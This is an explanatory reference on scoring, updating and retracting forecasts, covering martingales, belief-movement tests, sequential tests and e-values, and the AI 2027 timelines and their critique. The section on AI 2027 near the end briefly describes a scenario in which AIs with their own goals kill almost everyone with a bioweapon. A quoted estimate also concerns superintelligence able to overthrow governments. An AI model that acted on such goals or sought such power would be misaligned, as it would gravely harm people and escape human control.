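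Deadlines can also be unfair when an event happens earlier than a forecaster expected. Tetlock and Mellers imagine an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five, and it broke up in 1991. If the expert had given a breakup within five years a 10% chance and most colleagues had given it 1%, the result would favor the expert by ten to one, but a simple count of correct calls would mark them all wrong.

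A forecaster can fairly say "it almost happened" if a measured result was closer to their forecast than to rival forecasts. In Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, 49.4% voted Yes. Suppose one forecaster had expected a Yes vote of 52% and another 45%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three points. The first would have given Yes a 75% chance of winning and the second a 5% chance, so the No victory alone favors the second by nearly four to one. But the vote share favors the first by two to one, so the first forecast was better even though it had the wrong winner.

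This defense works only because both forecasters predicted a vote share in advance. Without those predictions, a supporter of the first forecaster could just as easily have cited a late speech or bad weather. Forecasters should apply the same standard to their successes. Tetlock found that experts often said a failed forecast had almost come true, but rarely admitted that a successful one had almost failed.

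## When should a forecaster update, and when retract?

When early evidence goes against a forecast, the forecaster can change a number, correct a mistake, rebuild the model behind the forecast, or retract it. People tend to call all four "updating", which makes it harder to tell whether the forecaster learned something new or made an error they could have avoided.

### Four responses and their tests

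Suppose a forecaster extrapolates benchmark scores and publishes a median year of 2032 for some AI milestone. Any of these could follow:

| Response | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a number | The forecast allowed for this result, and the forecaster could have said in advance how far it would move them | Scores come in slightly above the trend, and the median becomes 2031 |
| Correcting a mistake | The error was there on the day of publication, and the main conclusion survives without it | One score has the wrong date, and fixing it moves the median to 2031 |
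| Rebuilding the model | The model gave the result a very low probability, and a reasonable alternative gave it much more | Scores jump to a level that the model gave a 0.1% chance |
| Retracting | The evidence available at the time didn't support the forecast | The forecaster misread the scores, and the correct ones show no trend |

A forecaster might move a prediction from 2032 to 2031 to reflect new scores or to correct a wrong date in the original forecast. Only the wrong date is a criticism of the original forecast, because a careful reader could have found it on the day of publication.

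Deciding when a model needs rebuilding is harder. Every exact result is improbable, so the forecaster should ask how likely a result at least this surprising was. They also need an alternative model that makes the result more likely. Suppose they gave their own model a 95% chance of being right and a rival 5%, and the new scores had a 0.1% chance under their model and a 20% chance under the rival. The rival is now more than ten times as likely to be right (5% × 20% against 95% × 0.1%). If no plausible rival did better, the forecaster may have been unlucky, as anyone who makes a thousand predictions sometimes will be. It helps to decide in advance how improbable a result has to be to call the model into question.

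A new forecasting model may produce much the same date as the old one. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project wrote that its modeling had noticeably improved but its timelines had hardly changed.

When deciding whether to retract a forecast, forecasters should ignore everything that has happened since publication and ask whether the evidence available at the time supported it. If it didn't, they should withdraw the forecast even if it seems to be coming true. Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination would be a candidate for retraction even if Trump had lost, because no statistical model lay behind it.

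### How scientific journals handle the same problem

Journal editors face similar choices, and many follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Under its *Retraction guidelines* (2020), editors should consider retracting a paper if they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable because of a major error or fabrication. Plagiarism, unethical research and several other kinds of misconduct are also grounds. If the main findings still hold, a correction may be enough.

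A careful study does not need to be retracted just because later research fails to confirm it, and neither does a well-reasoned forecast that turns out to be wrong.

A retraction doesn't necessarily imply misconduct, though forecasters may avoid the word because it sounds like a confession. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors, and that unreliable findings can come from honest error or naive mistakes.

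Journal editors who don't yet know enough to correct or retract a paper can also publish an "expression of concern" if the doubts about it are substantial and credible. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends one if resolving the doubts will take some time, such as several months. Forecasters rarely do this, but one who suspects a serious flaw in a complicated model could publish a similar notice while checking it.

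According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a review may also need to be retracted if its conclusions rely on papers that journals have corrected or retracted. Forecasts can have the same problem. Many AI timelines rely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If METR found a serious error in those measurements, everyone who had based a forecast on them would need to check whether the forecast was still justified.

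The Committee on Publication Ethics says a retraction notice should link to the original paper and state who is retracting it and why. Forecasters should likewise keep their original probabilities public, or they could quietly delete forecasts that are going badly. A 90% forecast retracted a week before its deadline should still be scored, since people may have relied on it for years.

Forecasters should revise their numbers more readily than researchers revise their papers. A paper reports what researchers found at one time, and nobody expects them to revise it after every new study, but a forecaster who never revises is ignoring evidence.

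### Updates that average out to zero

As with early indicators, a forecaster who expects their probability to rise or fall on average should move it now. In symbols, where p₀ is today's probability and p₁ is tomorrow's:

expected value of p₁ = p₀

A sequence of forecasts is a martingale if the expected next forecast always equals the current one. The average change is then zero, but forecasters may still know which direction is more likely. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years if it hasn't already arrived, and the question is whether it will arrive within those five years. The forecast starts at 41%. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without the milestone, which lowers the forecast by 6.6 percentage points to 34%, and a 10% chance that the milestone arrives, which raises it by 59 points to 100%. The average change is zero because 0.9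 × 6.6 and 0.1 × 59 are both about 5.9.

If the milestone never arrives, the forecast will go from 41% to 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. Each of these updates is correct, and this path has a 59% chance of happening at the outset. A critic would therefore be wrong to conclude from five drops in a row that the forecaster was slow to admit the obvious.

The average-zero rule also limits how far expected news can move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by some date a 40% chance, and thinks an upcoming report is 80% likely to find that AI progress has sped up. That finding can raise the forecast to 50% at most. Even then, the forecast would have to fall to 0% if the report found otherwise, because 0.8 × 50% already equals the original 40%. Someone who jumps to 60% thought the finding was less likely than they said, had the wrong forecast before, or is overreacting.

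### Measuring how much a forecaster moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was or what it should have meant. They define two quantities for a yes-or-no question:

- movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² and so on
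- uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if they are learning a lot. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected movement from the initial forecast, p₀, to resolution is p₀(1 − p₀).

Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both will be heads:

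| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The path from 25% to 50% to 0% has more movement than average, but the person watching made no mistake.

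Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 30% to 60%, then to 25%, 65% and back to 30%. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.495. That is more than twice the 0.21 that a rational forecaster would expect over the whole life of the question, and the forecaster is no more certain than at the start. Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. Too little suggests that they underreact or read new evidence as support for their existing view.

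One forecast is rarely enough to tell whether a forecaster is updating rationally. Because movement can't be negative, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 42% chance of moving by 0.495 or more (0.21 ÷ 0.495). This is only an upper limit, but it shows that the path above doesn't prove irrational updating. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's test rejects rational updating with 95% confidence once movement passes 2.69, which would take about 17 swings between 30% and 70%. A single forecast that barely moves can't fail the test, because some questions do resolve through a long series of tiny changes.

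The test is useful only with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people in the geopolitical forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved unusually far on one question tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. Price movement for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty after the researchers removed very rapid changes.

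Passing this test doesn't show that a forecaster is good. Someone who says 50% until the answer comes out gives no information about it, yet the squared change in their forecast is exactly 0.25, as the test requires.

### Why a median can recede every year

Timeline forecasts often attract the complaint that AGI is always the same number of years away. This would be damning if a median date had to behave like a probability, but it doesn't. Suppose that from the start of 2027 a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and that it keeps not arriving:

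| At the start of | Chance of arrival that year | Median year | Chance by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2033 | 52% |
| 2028 | 10% | 2034 | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 2036 | 34% |
| 2033 | 10% | 2039 | 10% |

Each year without the milestone moves the forecaster's median date exactly one year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and learned nothing new about the yearly chance. There is a 53% chance that the milestone won't arrive before 2033, so a forecaster with correct probabilities will more likely than not have to move the median at least six years later.

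The mean date, unlike the median, does average out to its starting value. It starts at 2036. A year later there is a 10% chance that the milestone came in 2027 and a 90% chance that the mean has moved to 2037, which again averages 2036. But Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement in a mean date by itself proves irrationality. Swings between 2030 and 2050 would be alarming if the milestone had to fall in that range, but unremarkable if it might take centuries. To judge them, a critic needs the variance of the forecast, so the forecaster has to publish more than one date.

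Readers who have the whole distribution can calculate how much later the median should be after some years pass without the milestone. In the invented forecast near the start of this reference, the median was 2030. If the milestone doesn't happen in 2026 or 2027, the new median is 2032, assuming the 28% for 2031 to 2040 is spread evenly. A forecaster who then announces 2032 has only accounted for the passage of time, but one who announces 2038 has changed their mind about something else and should say what.

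If the event hasn't happened yet, the wait can only move a forecast's median date later. Forecasters who move their dates earlier must have seen other evidence or found a mistake. The original forecast's survival probability, the chance it gave of the event not having happened by now, separately measures how much the wait counts against that forecast.

### Do good forecasters take small steps?

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 participants in the same geopolitical tournament changed their forecasts on 481 questions. On average, people made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they changed one. The researchers divided them at the median for frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and for size (19 points), then checked their accuracy on other questions. The Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better:

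| | Small updates | Large updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| **Infrequent** | 0.394 | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made larger updates on one set of questions tended to have worse Brier scores on another (correlation 0.45). The tournament's superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by only 11 points at a time. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

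Forecasters who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to change. Their results therefore don't show that forecasters should make smaller changes. Those who updated often started no better than anyone else but improved more over time, probably because they were taking in more news.

Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if they had updated in smaller or larger steps. Smaller steps made final forecasts up to 4% worse. Steps 20 to 30% larger made them 0.3% better, and 65% of participants would have gained from larger steps. Selecting people who take small steps would have improved accuracy about 100 times as much as adjusting step sizes. Small steps therefore help identify skilled forecasters, but telling forecasters to take smaller steps would be poor advice.

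A bad first forecast can explain why forecasters in this study also moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, even though larger steps would have helped. Someone who starts at 80% when the evidence supports 20% may move a long way and still stop too early.

In the study's one real experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training, which covered base rates and combining sources but didn't recommend small steps. Trained participants became more accurate and took 12% smaller steps. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the improvement. That estimate is less certain than the effect of the training, because the researchers didn't randomly assign step size. Learning to start from base rates could have produced both better first forecasts and smaller changes.

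The results may also not carry over to AI. The typical question stayed open for less than three months. On 73% of the questions, timing mattered and nothing had changed by the deadline. On the rest, the link between small steps and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant. AI forecasters sometimes have to respond to one large piece of news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who always moves by five points would make both mistakes.

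### The admissions of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR reported, after studying internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Many people, including the AI Futures Project, then shortened their timelines. Two weeks later, Croxton wrote in Defense One (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026) that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The phrase "I was seriously wrong" could describe any of the four responses except a routine change of number, so it matters what each forecaster took back.

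Shortly before METR's report, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, made one of the more detailed admissions. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that his numbers for AI's abilities by the end of 2026, which he got by continuing existing trends, were too low. He stands by his main claim, that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028. He has changed a number, or corrected it if he misread the trends at the time, but he hasn't retracted his argument, because he still thinks it was sound.

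The mathematician Olle Häggström also changed his estimate without withdrawing an argument. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes himself as "shortening my timelines again" and now thinks enormous changes may well come within months. A few shifts in the same direction are only weak evidence that he reacted too little the previous time. Even if each shift were equally likely to be earlier or later, three in a row would agree a quarter of the time.

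The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the accusation more broadly in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", and asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If he is right, much of what looked like a reaction to news was people correcting a mistake, because the evidence had been available for months. His question is a good test because people who had already expected METR's finding had little reason to move far, as in the example where an 80% likely report could raise a forecast from 40% to at most 50%. People who hadn't expected it could reasonably move further. Few people recorded their expectations beforehand, so outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart.

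Mowshowitz also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. If so, many will move back after the next disappointing news, and the belief-movement test could detect this if applied to enough forecasters.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows AI development down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. If development continues at full speed and this doesn't happen, he will have no reason to retract the forecast, since he gave that outcome a two-in-three chance. But he should lower his estimate for similar periods unless he learns something else that supports it. If companies do slow down, what happens that year will be much weaker evidence about his forecast.

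In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil has kept a later date for full automation, with a median of 2040. Keeping a later date doesn't by itself mean he refused to update, since forecasters who give little weight to benchmarks should change their forecasts less after METR's report on well-specified tasks.

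## Can a stopping rule say when the evidence is enough?

Each new AI model gives people another chance to declare a forecast right or wrong. An evaluator who checks after every release and stops at the first striking result will often reach a false verdict, even if each check is sound on its own. A sequential stopping rule is meant to prevent this by fixing in advance how much evidence is enough.

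### The problem of repeated looks

Suppose two forecasters are equally good and an evaluator compares their scores. A standard statistical test calls a difference significant if luck alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. If the evaluator runs the test once, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If they keep testing and stop at the first significant difference, luck gets many chances to fool them:

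| Number of looks | False alarms, same growing record | False alarms, new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | Nearly 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Most figures in the middle column come from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017). They rise more slowly than the figures in the right-hand column because each look at a growing record includes all the earlier data. The right-hand figures better match a critic who turns to a different benchmark after every release and ignores the earlier ones.

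Researchers often check their results repeatedly while collecting data, without realizing the harm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher, lead author on a famous "power posing" study whose conclusion she later disavowed, recalled testing about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way. She wrote that this "seemed like saving money" at the time.

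One remedy is to plan the looks and make each test stricter. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson, a medical statistician, calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In 1977, Richard Peto suggested a threshold of 0.1% at four early looks and 5% at the last, which keeps the overall rate to at most 5.4%. Peto's scheme would suit a forecast reviewed once a year for five years, since only an overwhelming result would count before the final review.

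### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald found a method that allows a look after every observation. Manufacturers used it to check the quality of their products during the Second World War, and Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the theory. To compare a forecaster who gives every event an 80% chance with one who gives 60%, an evaluator would:

1. start with a likelihood ratio of one
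2. multiply it by 4/3 (80% ÷ 60%) whenever an event happens and by 1/2 (20% ÷ 40%) whenever one doesn't
3. decide for the 80% forecaster if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, decide for the 60% forecaster if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise continue

Let α be the acceptable chance of deciding for the 80% forecaster when the 60% forecaster is right, and β the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. The thresholds are:

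upper = (1 − β)/α

lower = β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the upper threshold is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower is 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so the evaluator needs evidence that favors one forecaster over the other by 19 to 1. This works because any series of results that reaches the upper threshold is at least 19 times as likely if the 80% forecaster is right as it is if the 60% forecaster is right. If such series occur 95% of the time when the 80% forecaster is right, they can occur at most 5% of the time when the 60% forecaster is right.

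Error rates of 10% would lower the requirement to nine to one, and rates of 1% would raise it to 99 to one. The two error rates can also differ. If α is 1% and β is 20%, a verdict for the 80% forecaster requires a ratio of 80 to one, but a verdict for the 60% forecaster requires only about five to one.

The 19 to one rule would decide for the 80% forecaster if eleven events in a row happened, and for the 60% forecaster if five in a row did not. Real records are mixed, so the rule takes about 30 questions on average. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of questions would need about 55. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

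The guarantee applies only if one of the two forecasters is right. If the events happen about 71% of the time, the test takes about 50 questions on average and is then about equally likely to favor either forecaster.

### Betting against a forecaster

Ramdas and colleagues describe a newer approach that treats evidence as winnings. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own odds. Suppose the forecaster gives every event a 60% chance and the skeptic believes the chance is 80%. The skeptic can arrange each bet so that their money grows by a factor of 4/3 if the event happens and halves if it doesn't. If the forecaster is right, the average factor is:

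0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1

The skeptic can't expect to profit if the odds are correct, so large winnings are evidence that the odds are wrong. The skeptic's money is an example of an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here, the money equals Wald's likelihood ratio. Ramdas and colleagues explain that no other way of betting has a higher expected growth rate if the skeptic's probabilities are correct.

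Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a skeptic can get rich by luck. If M is the skeptic's money after t bets, and the forecaster's probabilities are right, then for any c of at least one:

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

The skeptic has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the betting continues. Suppose the skeptic plans to quit at $20. If the chance of getting there were 10%, the skeptic would expect to finish with at least $2, which is impossible in a fair game that started with $1.

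With an e-value, the evaluator can check the evidence after each result and stop for any reason, such as a striking success or a lack of funding, whereas Wald's test requires a stopping rule chosen beforehand. The skeptic only has to place each bet before seeing its result. The skeptic should also never bet everything on an event, however certain it seems, because if it doesn't happen there is no money left to bet and later evidence can't win any back.

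A threshold of 20 can be too strict when there are few questions. If a forecaster's 60% probabilities are correct, ten events out of ten will happen only 0.6% of the time, yet that result leaves the skeptic with just $17.76. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an evaluator who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a lower threshold. The evaluator may still stop early, but can lose the guarantee by continuing past the maximum.

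### Comparing forecasters over time

Winning bets against one forecaster shows that their probabilities are wrong, but not that a rival's are better. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, therefore designed e-values that compare two forecasters' scores. Under the Brier score, a 60% forecast has a better expected score than an 80% forecast exactly when the true probability is below 70%, the midpoint. To test the 60% forecast against the 80% one, the skeptic therefore bets at odds of 70% instead of 60%. Their money is multiplied by 0.80/0.70 if the event happens and by 0.20/0.30 if it doesn't.

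This protects against the case where both forecasters are somewhat wrong. But if the 80% forecaster is exactly right, reaching 20 to one takes about 117 questions on average instead of 33.

Henzi and Ziegel simulated two equally accurate forecasters on 600 questions. An ordinary 5% test gave false alarms 12% of the time when the evaluator could also stop at three earlier points. Their e-values kept the false alarm rate within 5% but were worse at detecting real differences.

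Henzi and Ziegel's method tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as another on every occasion. Evidence against that might show only that the other forecaster is sometimes better, for example on Sundays. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test which forecaster is better on average. The two tests can give very different results. For two methods of forecasting rain at Frankfurt airport, Henzi and Ziegel's e-value reached 160 billion. Choe and Ramdas agreed that one method had been better at some point, but found too little evidence that it was better on average.

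They also compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Because either set of forecasts might turn out better, they split the 5% error rate between the two possibilities and required an e-value of 40. The final e-value in favor of the betting odds was 2,979. But the advantage was tiny, between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in the average Brier score, and it became clear only after about 10,000 games, roughly four seasons.

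Forecasts that look further ahead are harder to compare because forecasters make new ones before the old ones resolve. Henzi and Ziegel compared a rain-forecasting method with a simplified version of itself. At Frankfurt, the e-value in favor of the full version was about 2,400 for forecasts one day ahead but only 3.2 for forecasts five days ahead. An ordinary test found a significant difference in both cases. They attribute the drop in the e-value to the weaker method for combining e-values that longer delays require. AI forecasts often look years ahead, so many overlap.

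### A 19 to one rule for timelines

No outcome within ten years would meet a threshold of 19 to one in the disagreement between forecasters A and B about when a milestone would arrive. Arrival in year 1 or 2 would favor A by ten to one, and later arrival would be weaker evidence. Ten years without the milestone would favor B by only 13 to one. Wald's test assumes that more observations are always available, but a milestone arrives only once.

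A threshold of nine to one, which corresponds to error rates of 10%, would sometimes produce a verdict. If the evaluator checks at the end of years 1, 2, 4 and 10, the chances are:

| Result within ten years | If A's forecast is right | If B's forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict for A | 50% | 5% |
| Verdict for B | 5% | 65% |
| No verdict | 45% | 30% |

Wrong verdicts are rarer than the nominal 10%, but the evaluator often gets no verdict. More milestones would help. If A and B each gave a second, independent milestone the same probabilities they gave the first, and both milestones arrived in year 2, the evidence would favor A by 100 to one.

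### Should the stopping rule matter?

Many Bayesians object to this approach because they think the evidence depends on the results, not on the evaluator's plans. Suppose two evaluators have the same record, in which eight of ten events happened. One had planned to ask ten questions, and the other had planned to stop at the second event that didn't happen, which was the tenth. For both, the likelihood ratio favors the forecaster who gave each event an 80% chance over the one who gave each 60%, by 2.5 to one.

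A standard test of the 60% forecast gives the two evaluators different results. If the forecast is right, the evaluator who planned to ask ten questions had a 17% chance of seeing at least eight of the events happen. The evaluator who planned to stop at the second failure had only a 7% chance of reaching the tenth question or later before that failure came. It seems strange that an evaluator's private intentions should make the same record more or less surprising.

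The Bayesian argument is correct when the hypotheses are exact and the prior odds reflect what the reader believed before seeing any data. For a reader who starts with even odds, a ratio of 19 to one means a 95% probability for the favored hypothesis, whether the reader reaches it at a planned end or after looking at the data 50 times. Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned peeking doesn't affect someone with such a prior.

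But people often use convenient default priors instead. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, reports that stopping rules leave Bayesian measures of evidence unaffected only when the prior and the hypotheses meet specific conditions. Medical regulation is also cautious. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* treats controlling the overall false-alarm rate across all looks at the data as the primary concern, even though the trials it describes are Bayesian.

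Choosing a rival forecast after seeing the results makes the comparison misleading under either view. If five events in a row happen, a rival invented afterward that gave each a 100% chance beats the 60% forecaster by about 13 to one. If an evaluator keeps changing the rival to fit the record, the ratio will eventually pass any threshold, even if the 60% forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A Bayesian can avoid this by dividing the prior probability among the possible rivals before seeing the results.

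When two forecasters have published exact probabilities, there is little left to dispute about how to measure the evidence between them. A Bayesian measures it by the likelihood ratio, and a skeptic who bets against one forecaster using the other's probabilities multiplies their stake by the same ratio. Both can therefore accept it, and an evaluator can check it as often as they like.

### Limits for AI forecasts

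These methods work well for baseball and rain, where forecasters answer thousands of similar questions. Forecasts about AI cover far fewer events, and many of them share causes. Ramdas and colleagues explain that evaluators can multiply e-values from related questions if each bet takes the earlier results into account, so forecasters would have to update their probabilities as results arrive. If they forecast everything at once, the safe method is to average the e-values. If ten linked benchmark results each gave evidence of four to three, the average would also be four to three, while multiplying them would give about 18 to one.

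Vague hypotheses are another obstacle. "AGI is coming soon" doesn't give a probability for any particular result, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for it. A skeptic could turn it into five exact forecasts and divide the $1 equally among them. If only one of the five did well, it would need a ratio of 100 to one to reach $20, compared with 20 to one if the whole $1 had been on that forecast. The higher requirement is fair because the skeptic didn't have to commit to one forecast.

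Disputes about resolution can weaken even strong evidence. A gave the milestone a 30% chance of arriving in year 2, and B gave it 3%. Suppose the judges who decide whether it arrived that year make mistakes 10% of the time in either direction. They would announce an arrival 34% of the time if A is right and 12.4% of the time if B is right. An announcement would therefore favor A by only 2.7 to one, compared with ten to one if the judges made no mistakes. Most of the loss comes from false announcements, which are common compared with the 3% chance B gave to a real arrival.

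### Verdicts and precautions

Governments and companies often have to act before any of these tests could finish. How likely a harm must be to justify a precaution depends on the precaution's drawbacks and what it might prevent, which is a separate question from how much evidence is needed to judge a forecaster.

Suppose an unprepared country would suffer $50 billion of damage if the milestone arrived in the next two years. A precaution that prevents all the damage is worth its cost if the chance of arrival is higher than that cost divided by $50 billion. A puts the chance at 50% and B puts it at 5%, so a reader who gives them equal weight should put it at 27.5%.

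| Cost of the precaution | Chance needed | Worth it for A? | Worth it for an undecided reader? | Worth it for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| $15 billion | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| $30 billion | 60% | No | No | No |

A and B would both agree to spend $1 billion and both refuse to spend $30 billion, so at those costs the country doesn't need to know which of them is the better forecaster. At costs in between, evidence about the forecasters could change the decision, and the country has to weigh the value of waiting for that evidence against the danger of being unprepared.

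A forecaster's warning can also justify action after the evidence has turned against them. After two years without the milestone, the evidence favors B by nearly two to one, but the reader should still give a 22% chance of arrival in the following two years. Action could be justified even if the odds against A's forecast reached 19 to one, leaving it a 5% chance of being right. If A still gave a 50% chance of arrival in the next two years, that forecast alone would add 2.5 percentage points to the reader's estimate, enough to justify the $1 billion precaution.

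A case from medicine shows the danger of confusing the two thresholds. For ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling comatose patients to 33–34°C after cardiac arrest. Wetterslev and colleagues explain that a combined analysis of four trials had suggested a 17% lower risk of death, right at the usual 5% threshold, but the trials had included fewer than half the patients needed to confirm an effect of that size. After they adjusted for this and for repeated looks at the data, the results were compatible with anything from a 37% lower risk of death to a 12% higher one.

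During those ten years, nobody ran another trial comparing this treatment with no cooling. A later trial compared cooling to 33°C with cooling to 36°C, and adding its results to the earlier ones removed the apparent benefit. Wetterslev and colleagues concluded that the original finding was a false positive. Cooling might have been a reasonable guess at first, but doctors could have kept testing it while they used it. A government that takes precautions because of A's forecast can likewise keep scoring both forecasters and change its policy as the evidence grows.

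## What happened to the AI 2027 forecasts?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might overtake humans. By January 2026, newspapers were reporting that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his dates. By November, he and his colleagues had brought them forward again and expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

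### What the scenario claimed

Eli Lifland, another co-author, retells the story in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI companies spend 2025 and 2026 making AI better at coding, and by early 2026 AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating all coding. It then improves itself so fast that about a year later it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, companies keep racing, and in 2030 AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky.

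The authors didn't think events would unfold exactly as AI 2027 describes. Lifland said on AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that he thinks they gave its AIs' particular goals a 10% or 20% chance.

AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median year for it when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so both thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. The team kept the original dates because changing them would have meant a lot of rewriting, and because most members still thought 2027 was the most likely single year or close to it.

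The team also published two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, with medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be missing something.

### A critique that didn't wait for results

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of these models. It was too early to tell when AI would automate coding, so titotal examined how the team had built the models.

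One of the models extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. It assigned a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Titotal objected that superexponential growth had no empirical support and that the formula for it was arbitrary.

An invented example shows why this matters so much. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, the next doubling takes six months, and automating coding requires tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings:

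| | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes six months | 16 hours | 5.5 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 hours | 3.4 years |

After two years, the forecast horizons differ by less than one doubling, and noise in the measurements could easily hide that difference. But the forecast dates for AI automating coding differ by about two years. On the second curve, the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

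Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes:

| Titotal's objection | Lifland's reply |
|---|---|
| A graph the team had shared didn't match the model's typical results | Conceded |
| An argument about companies' public and internal models didn't support faster doublings | Conceded, and removed the argument |
| The model's forecasts for the benchmark RE-Bench clashed with its forecasts for time horizons | Conceded that the team should perhaps have left RE-Bench out |
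| The team adjusted its RE-Bench forecasts by judgment | Defended the adjustment, but agreed the team should have explained it better |
| The data didn't support superexponential growth | Disputed, since a model that included every important factor couldn't have data for all of them |

Lifland added that someone who accepted the team's other assumptions would get more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, even if they were sure growth wouldn't be superexponential. He also called the model the "least bad" one available, which is a reason to consult it but doesn't make it reliable.

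He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's median much, and later added that it plausibly might. In July, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down.
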